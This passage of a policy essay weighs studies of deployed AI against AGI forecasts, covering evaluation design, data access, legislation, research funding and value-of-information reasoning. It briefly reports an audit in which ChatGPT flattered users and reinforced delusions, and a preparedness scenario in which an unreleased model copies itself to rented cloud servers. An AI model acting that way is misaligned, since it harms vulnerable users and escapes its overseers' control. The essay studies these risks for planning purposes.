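1. **Define "new".** Political scientists and agency staff might agree that a problem is new if it appears in neither the proposal nor the agency's own assessment of it, and is specific enough to act on.
2. **Establish the right answer.** People have to read all 10,000 comments. A random sample of 500 would contain one of the 20 reports on average, and would have a 36 per cent chance of containing none. At two minutes each, a full reading takes about 333 hours, and a second reader doubles that.
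3. **Vary the difficulty.** Computer scientists add invented comments about other new problems. Some problems appear once and others 5 or 50 times, in both plain and legal language.
4. **Repeat the test.** They run each system many times, because the same model can write different summaries of the same comments.
5. **Score two things separately.** One score is the share of comments covered, and the other is how often the summary reports each new problem.
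6. **Test people too.** Officials read the comments in the time they would normally have, since a tired official may also miss the 20.

The results for the logout problem might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | System A: summary only | System B: summary and a list of unusual comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments covered by the summary | 99% | 97% |
| Runs that brought the problem to officials' attention | 2 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
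| Comments staff still have to read | 0 | 300 |

An agency that looked only at coverage would choose System A. System B takes staff ten hours of reading, a small fraction of the 333 hours needed to read everything.

Finding the problem helps only if officials act on it, so the team could give officials the output of either A or B at random and see whether they propose a longer time limit. If officials who received the list were no more likely to propose one, an observer might find out why. Perhaps the lawyers had already approved the text, or nobody had the authority to change the website.

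### Who controls the data?

A public agency can share its comments, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, acknowledged that competition gives companies a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would benefit the public. Outsiders also cannot check most of what companies do publish.

Besides publishing its own findings, Anthropic ran a trial in which researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential business information and accuracy. Anthropic also released the data the researchers had received. It altered or removed categories covering less than 5 per cent of conversations in each study, and told the researchers why.

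However, Anthropic chose the three groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and it paid for the analysis. It also left out business customers, so the results reveal little about AI that companies have built into their own operations. The work was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three teams had not finished their reports when Anthropic described the trial in August. Anthropic has not decided whether it can expand the scheme, which gives outsiders no right to data that a company would rather keep.

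Researchers can study deployed AI to some extent without the companies' help. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses posts from a public forum, which anyone can collect, alongside a timeline of OpenAI's releases. But people who post about ChatGPT are probably more enthusiastic or angrier than most of its users. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, has too much casual and creative use to represent Claude's users. Some questions that Anthropic's partners had tested on WildChat gave misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

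### Are the disciplines ready?

Farrell's complaint that the social sciences are unprepared is more about how they are organised than about individual talent. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he acknowledges that every discipline has some people working on AI, but says there are too few of them and little systematic debate. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, he traces the division between economics, political science and sociology to the upheavals of the nineteenth century. AI affects markets, governments and social life together, and Farrell suggests that studying it may eventually require a hybrid of computer science and social science.

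Career incentives tend to keep the disciplines apart. A computer scientist can often publish at a conference within months, whereas an economist or sociologist may wait years for a journal to accept a paper. A social scientist who spends a year observing one ministry may get a single article out of it, about a model the ministry no longer uses. A computer scientist who spends that year cleaning the ministry's records may have little to publish at a conference.

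Still, collaboration has changed computer science before. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) describe how the information scientist Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst showed that existing law could not deal with algorithmic bias. Partly in response, machine-learning researchers started the large subfield of algorithmic fairness.

Farrell's verdict applies less to economics than to political science or sociology. Economists already had payroll records and methods for analysing them, and one team now plans monthly updates. Nobody has a comparable monthly record of how ministries or courts use AI.

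The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci leads the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, one of the groups trying to combine the disciplines. Its members have backgrounds in sociology, public policy, statistics and computer science, and 20 undergraduates help with the research. In its *Executive Summary*, the lab argues that technologists tend to judge a new technology by its effect on individuals and miss what happens when millions use it. A few thousand cars made city streets cleaner by replacing horses, but mass ownership created suburbs, traffic jams and pollution.

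The lab's audit tested whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and conspiracy theories. Kirgis and colleagues wrote 14 opening scenarios, including several about mania and psychosis, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ordinary chat window and through the API, which programmers use to reach a model directly. That made 56 conversations. Research assistants pasted the messages into the chat window, and two people graded every reply.

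Almost all automated tests use the API, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat window than through the API. A test that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although GPT-5 was still clearly better in the chat window, where ordinary users would meet it. When the team tested the same API connection again two months later, the behaviour had reversed. An audit that gives only a model's name, without the date and means of access, may soon no longer describe how the model behaves.

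The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, but the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the team used. A bigger limitation is that no real users took part, so the audit can show how ChatGPT responds to someone who seems delusional, but not how many such people use it or what happens to them afterwards.

Peter Kirgis, one of the audit's two lead authors, works with Tufekci and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. His website lists among his current projects one with Tufekci's lab on how common it is for people to become attached to chatbots. The project combines simulated conversations with large datasets and population surveys, which could supply the numbers the audit lacked.

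## Does attention to AGI take attention and money from present effects?

Projects like those at Tufekci's lab need funders, researchers and officials who will act on the results. Many critics of AGI forecasting think that talk of AGI draws all of them away. This crowding-out claim can mean that:

- the public worries less about the harm AI is doing now;
- legislators and officials spend less time on it;
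- funders spend less money on studying it;
- fewer researchers build careers on it.

Evidence for one of these does not settle the others. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever even if foundations stopped funding research on it.

The claim also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million of its $10 million AI budget on present effects. As interest in AGI grows, the foundation doubles the budget and spends $12 million on present effects, so their share falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If interest in AGI caused the increase, researchers studying present effects have gained $4 million. If the foundation would have doubled the budget anyway and kept the old shares, they would have received $16 million, so they have lost $4 million.

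### Do warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms?

Only the claim about public concern has been tested directly in an experiment. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

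Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

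One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The headlines were also about catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive.

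The experiments provide no evidence about funding or legislation. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose which subjects to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

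If anything, campaigners have found it hard to keep the public interested in the risk of extinction from AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What do legislators work on?

American states have mostly legislated about AI already in use. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to enact a broad safety law for the most advanced models, and Connecticut had passed a narrow one protecting whistleblowers. The pattern was similar a year earlier. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025),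 bills on advanced models and "AI safety" together made up 8.3 per cent of the total, while bills on governments' own use of AI made up 14.6 per cent.

Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including Colorado's decision to greatly weaken its 2024 law. Critics can point to this as a serious loss, but he does not blame attention to AGI for it. He thinks pressure from the Trump administration, which has tried to limit state AI laws, may have steered legislators towards subjects such as child safety.

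Interest in AI's expected benefits may draw more attention away from present harms than interest in AGI does. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss only briefly.

*What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to search for statements by members of Congress and concluded that awareness of AGI was not widespread among them. For 151 members, Claude found no substantial statement about AI of any kind. Some members do take AGI seriously, however. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson telling a hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

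None of these figures measures how people use their time. A committee can work for months on a single bill about advanced models, and nobody knows what it would have done instead.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, formalized and tested the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. According to this argument, it does so by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies direct discussion towards the future and leading politicians to legislate for it. They found little evidence that such talk has these effects, and argued that attention to one danger can increase attention to another.

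Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, so he has an interest in the answer. One of their examples is out of date. They noted that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. A year later, California enacted a law on the most advanced models. They concede that some trade-offs can arise. For instance, removing biased text from training data might reduce discrimination but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

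### Papers, careers and grants

The best data on research come from publications. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. "Safety" papers were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" papers were about harms to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

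| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Silva concludes that safety research is overshadowing ethics research. Safety did grow faster, and at the seven conferences not devoted to ethics, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. But across all ten conferences, the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. If safety had never grown, ethics might have grown even faster, or the researchers who went into safety might have worked on making models more capable.

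Very little of this safety research was about when AGI will arrive. Only six of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about strategy or forecasting, although forecasters often publish elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave well.

Few papers of either kind studied AI in use. Silva found evidence from deployed systems in 0.8 per cent of safety papers and 4.8 per cent of ethics papers. If every safety paper had instead been an ethics paper, and used such evidence at the ethics papers' rate, the ten conferences would have gained fewer than 90 studies of deployed systems in six years. This calculation leaves out economists and sociologists, who mostly publish in journals. Within computer science, researchers' habits and lack of access to data are probably bigger obstacles to this research than competition from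 AI safety.

The two fields have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that about 83 per cent of collaboration was within a single field. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), 95.4 per cent of papers do not engage with the other field. But this separation is not evidence that one field takes attention or money from the other. That would happen if, for example, a student who might have studied AI in hospitals chose to study deceptive models instead, and co-authorship records do not capture such choices. A survey asking new doctoral students what else they had considered would be more informative.

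There is even less evidence about money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the largest funder of AI safety work lists 184 grants for 2025 in its fund for transformative AI. For present effects, *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)* (Klein, 2026), an article for a company that helps people find grants, describes Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that ten foundations launched in October 2025. A number of grants can't be compared with a sum of money, and neither figure shows what the donors would have funded otherwise. The safety funder supports about a dozen causes, so its AI grants may have taken money from causes unrelated to AI.

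### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also move resources by changing what people expect, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues illustrate it with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies began to treat the trend as a schedule, each planning its research on the expectation that its rivals would keep up. By 1994 the industry's association was using the trend as the baseline for its technology plans. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

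Like Moore's law, forecasts of early AGI could be self-fulfilling if they attract money and talent that bring AGI closer. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. A forecast can also be self-defeating, for instance if it alarms governments into restricting development. The comparison with Moore's law is imperfect because engineers could count the components on a chip, but there is no agreed measure of progress towards AGI.

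Forecasts can influence what they predict, which also makes it harder to judge forecasters. If investors pay for more data centres because they believe a forecast, and AI then improves on schedule, the forecaster was right partly because of that investment.

### The case that AGI talk has done harm

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". If people believe AGI is inevitable because some company will build it even if another doesn't, regulation looks pointless or even dangerous. AI Now also thinks such talk leads people to undervalue practical knowledge. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have opposed facial recognition in schools, but people who expect AI to transform everything treat engineers as the experts on hospitals and schools too.

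The first argument fits federal policy better than state policy, since states kept passing laws about chatbots and insurers. Even at the federal level, rivalry with China and corporate lobbying could have produced much the same policy without any belief in AGI.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warn that AGI is both near and dangerous wanted to slow AI down, but gave its developers free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. Meanwhile, he writes, cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography received too little attention.

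The warnings may well have helped the companies, but Marcus does not show how much. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the investment boom after 2022: ChatGPT impressed people. Most of the companies' revenue also presumably comes from customers who want the existing products. Marcus also treats the warnings as hype, which is harder to defend after 18 months in which most forecasters underestimated AI.

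Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a striking example of harm. Soon after Donald Trump won a second term, one of them asked a person close to Musk's DOGE project whether firing large numbers of expert staff would endanger national security. The person replied that this was not a problem, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

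This is a single conversation with an unnamed person, reported by two critics of AGI forecasting. It shows that someone near the project used an AGI date to dismiss a question about existing staff, but not that belief in that date caused any particular cut. The person may have wanted a smaller government for other reasons and found the date convenient. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that the cuts had many overlapping causes. Better evidence would be internal memos that gave AGI as a reason for cuts, or a pattern of the deepest cuts at agencies whose leaders expected AGI soonest.

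The reasoning was bad even for someone who expected AGI soon. It assumed that AGI was certain to arrive in 2026 and that agencies could use it at once. By November 2026, even the AI 2027 team thought that AI able to automate all white-collar work was still to come. Someone who had given AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2026 would have had to plan for the 80 per cent chance that it would not, and that the government would still need its experts.

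### What concern about AGI has produced

Worry about advanced AI has also led to funding for research on present systems. It helped to create Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, and Sarma and colleagues list both among the organisations that test AI independently. METR is interested in dangerous capabilities, but it also ran one of the best-known studies of AI in use, a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down.

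The same worry lies behind laws that require companies to disclose more. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents to regulators. The Illinois bill would add yearly outside audits. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* explains that such obligations focus on outcomes such as weapons of mass destruction, or a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Wrongful rejections of thousands of benefits claims would fall far below that threshold. According to Silva, most companies' own frameworks also contain no trigger for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it.

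These laws could still help researchers who study present effects, because they give regulators staff, reporting channels and some experience dealing with AI companies. Legislators could extend the reporting rules to smaller harms more easily than create a new system.

Defenders of forecasting also argue that if independent researchers stopped, company leaders would continue. Investors and ministers would still hear predicted dates for AGI from people who profit from excitement about AI, and whose predictions have been slightly too optimistic. AI Now could reply that critics can challenge those dates by explaining what current systems do badly, without offering a date of their own. That works against a claim that AGI has nearly arrived, but it is less useful to an official who needs an estimate to plan for 2032.

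Forecasters can act as a check on AI companies only if they are independent of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. They cite the mathematics test FrontierMath as a case of limited independence. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

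## Which decisions need a forecast, and which need evidence from use?

A funder choosing between an AGI forecast and a study of AI in use could start by asking which result might change what somebody does. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If a minister will sign a bill whatever the research finds, even accurate research has no value for that decision.

Health economists use the idea to set research priorities. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, take the example of a health service deciding whether to introduce cancer screening. The service does not know exactly how common the cancer is, how often the test misses it or how much early treatment helps. Analysts estimate how uncertain each quantity is and how likely a better estimate is to prevent a wrong decision. The money may be best spent on studying the test's accuracy, even if another quantity is more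 uncertain, because that other quantity might not affect the decision. By 2015, NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, had used the method for over a decade, but few research funders had adopted it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to prepare for AGI arriving within ten years. Preparation costs 10 units, and being unprepared when AGI arrives costs 100. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in that period, and e the share of the loss that preparation would avert. The government should prepare if:

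100 × p × e > 10

| p | e | Expected saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 | Prepare |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | Prepare |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Do not prepare |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | Do not prepare |

If e is 0.9, the government should prepare when p is above about 0.11. A forecast that raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore doesn't change the decision, but one that raises p from 0.05 to 0.3 does. A study can matter just as much. If p is 0.3 and researchers discover that e is 0.2 instead of 0.9, the government should not spend money on preparing.

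The government can also estimate what research is worth before paying for it. Suppose that p is 0.3 and that e is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. Preparing without more research saves 16.5 on average, or 6.5 after subtracting the cost of preparing. If a study revealed the true value of e, the government would prepare if e were 0.9, for a gain of 17, and do nothing if it were 0.2. The average gain would be 8.5 instead of 6.5, so the study is worth 2 units.

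A forecast that would put p at either 0.2 or 0.4 is worth nothing here, since the government would prepare in both cases. A forecast that would put p at either 0.05 or 0.55, with equal chances, is worth about 3.6, more than the study. This assumes that the government can trust the forecast. Nobody has been able to score a forecast of AGI yet, so a cautious official would change p by less than the forecaster did, and the forecast would be worth less.

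The example uses invented numbers and covers a single all-or-nothing decision. A real government could prepare a little, watch what happens and decide again next year. That flexibility makes waiting more attractive for quick preparations and less attractive for those that take years.

Nobody can measure e for AGI directly either, but past programmes offer some evidence. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of wage insurance for Americans who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The insurance shortened their unemployment by almost four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers had other jobs to go to, and there might be far fewer after AGI.

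### Which forecasting questions are informative?

Popular forecasting questions are not always useful. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

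One of the popular questions, about machines matching human intelligence, scored 0.14 per cent of the maximum. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 12 times as much. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34 per cent, was about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response.

Eight people are a very small sample, and these eight were relatively sceptical about the danger. The experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had made AI safe. The scores also measure changes of belief, which have no practical value unless somebody acts on them. But the result is a reason to doubt that the date people argue about most is the most useful thing to forecast.

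### RAND's way of matching policies to evidence

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials base security policy on what AI has been shown to be able to do, and plan for the earlier plausible timelines. They say policy on jobs and training can mostly follow measured changes in employment, wages and productivity.

Other investments are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Governments will need technical staff, the ability to test AI systems and track progress, and forums for international talks. Sarma and colleagues would also fund research, training and computing steadily, because stopping and restarting with every new forecast is expensive.

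Some policies make sense only if AI develops on a particular timeline. The case for strict safety rules in the near future depends on powerful AI coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs is reasonable only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives.

They make an exception for support for displaced workers, which takes a long time to set up and has to exist before the job losses begin. Payments can still wait for evidence once the system is built. A legislature could create wage insurance in 2027 and start payments only when employment in an occupation falls by a set amount. Studies of AI in use, such as the American payroll research, would help legislators decide whom to cover.

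According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power from AGI, so waiting would fail here too. Countries might agree today to share control of AGI, because each fears that another will build it first. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has little reason to agree. Negotiators can't learn how long they have from studies of chatbots in offices, so they need some forecast of when AGI will arrive and who will build it.

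### Is it worse to prepare too little or too much?

People who expect AGI soon often argue that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have hired experts and built testing laboratories earlier than necessary, but both will have been useful anyway.

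Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case, that excessive caution does harm that is easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to present problems. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open models and prevent defenders from using AI. They may also stop research that would have led to something valuable, a loss that nobody can measure.

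The two sides partly have different preparations in mind. A testing laboratory is cheap and useful on any timeline, but a badly designed licensing law could do lasting damage. In the worked example, with e at 0.9, preparation that costs 10 is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 11 per cent, and preparation that costs 60 is worthwhile if it is above 67 per cent. Acting early on a forecast can do harm even when the forecast is roughly right, as it would have if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

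Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of spending. If the loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, preparation would be worthwhile at a probability of just over 0.1 per cent, which hardly anyone could rule out. The best protection is to ask for evidence about e, because a measure that averts none of the loss is a waste of money however large the loss would be.

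For testing AI systems, Sarma and colleagues accept that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building a laboratory too early. On the general dispute, they look for actions that do reasonably well in several futures. This is sensible for choosing among cheap measures, but it helps little with an expensive law that would be valuable in one future and harmful in another. To decide on such a law, a government still has to judge how likely each future is.

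### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A 20 per cent chance of a disaster tells a minister very little about whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if some other event occurs or if somebody takes a certain action. The forecast effect of a policy is then:

effect = chance of the outcome with the policy − chance of the outcome without it

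*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives an example of a forecast that depends on what AI can do. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A health ministry can use that higher figure without knowing when AGI will arrive. It should find out whether any model has those abilities and take the answer seriously.

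Experiments can then improve the forecast. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also expected the risk to be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in people's performance. The trial was probably more informative for a biosecurity official than a study of ordinary use or a prediction about AGI would have been.

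Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts to find out why economists disagree about AI. They described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. Economists gave an average probability of 14 per cent to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast of yearly economic growth in 2030 was 2.0 per cent with slow progress, 2.6 per cent with moderate and 3.3 per cent with rapid.

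The researchers then divided up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts of growth were spread:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | about 84% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16% |
| Disagreement about which scenario was likely | 0.3% |

The economists disagreed much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. If they are right, knowing today how capable AI will be in 2030 would resolve little of their disagreement. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely but forecast much the same economic outcomes.

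This is a point in favour of studying effects, although a smaller one than the table suggests. Much of each economist's uncertainty presumably concerns recessions, wars and other events that research on AI cannot predict. The scenarios also combined software with robots, so two people who imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines. The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagree mainly about the AI. Karger and colleagues accept that their survey may have missed those who expect the most extreme progress. The economists may also be wrong. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have moved their answers closer to past figures.

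Averages also hide the outcomes a government might most want to prepare for. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 per cent now to 55 per cent by 2050, though they were much less certain of this forecast than of their overall ones.

The survey also covered economists' views on particular policies. They expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point in their overall forecast, and by a full point if AI progressed rapidly. They expected paying every adult $1,000 a month to lower participation by two points in both cases. On these figures, better information about the pace of AI would change how much retraining is expected to help, but not whether it helps.

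It is less clear whether officials use such forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post by someone who was once the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold, argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* reports that the British government and an American intelligence agency both closed their internal forecasting markets.

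The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one modest public example, forecasts that AI would soon master existing benchmarks helped persuade a large donor to fund better ones. The chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the matter, also said that conditional forecasts about policies are often the most useful kind, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them.

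### Should a warning sign trigger action automatically?

Some AI companies have tried to avoid predicting dates by making "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction, then its developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such commitments settle in advance who will act and how, without anyone having to know when the condition will be met. Until then, they also require little of developers apart from testing.

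Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should tie strategic responses to indicators in this way. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, people dispute what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use milestones, such as the several-week software projects mentioned earlier, to prompt officials to reconsider their plans.

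Thresholds are especially hard to set for the danger that people will lose control of AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities would make this possible, or at what level. People may argue even over a numerical threshold, as Anthropic and METR did over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

But a review can simply lead to another review, and a company or ministry under pressure may keep finding reasons to wait. Automatic responses therefore seem best for steps that are quick and easy to reverse, such as delaying a release for a month of tests. A new law or a large spending programme needs more judgement.

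A trigger still requires a forecast if the response is slow. Suppose a safeguard takes 11 months to build and the dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has recently done. The ability will double about three times while people build the safeguard, so the trigger has to go off when the ability reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every seven months, the trigger could go off at a third of that level. Whoever sets the trigger therefore needs to forecast that one ability over the next year.

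Governments can also prepare without a probability or a trigger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers, and asking who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. If officials cannot answer these questions, they have found a gap that needs filling whether AGI is five or 30 years away.

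The table applies these distinctions to six decisions.

| Decision | Evidence that matters most | Would a forecast of when AGI will arrive help? |
|---|---|---|
| Should a benefits office buy a particular AI system? | A field trial of that system on similar claims | Hardly, unless the contract lasts many years |
| Should a company release a model that might help someone make a pathogen? | Tests before release, and trials of how much the model helps people in a laboratory | No |
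| When should a hospital replace its encryption? | How long replacement takes, how long records must stay private, and a forecast of when attackers could break the encryption | Very little |
| Should a government build a larger system of support for displaced workers? | The chance of widespread automation before the system could be ready, and results from earlier programmes | Yes, as a rough probability |
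| When should that system start paying out? | Frequent data on jobs, hiring and wages | No |
| Should countries negotiate now over who will control AGI? | The chance that one country or company will pull ahead before the talks end | Yes |
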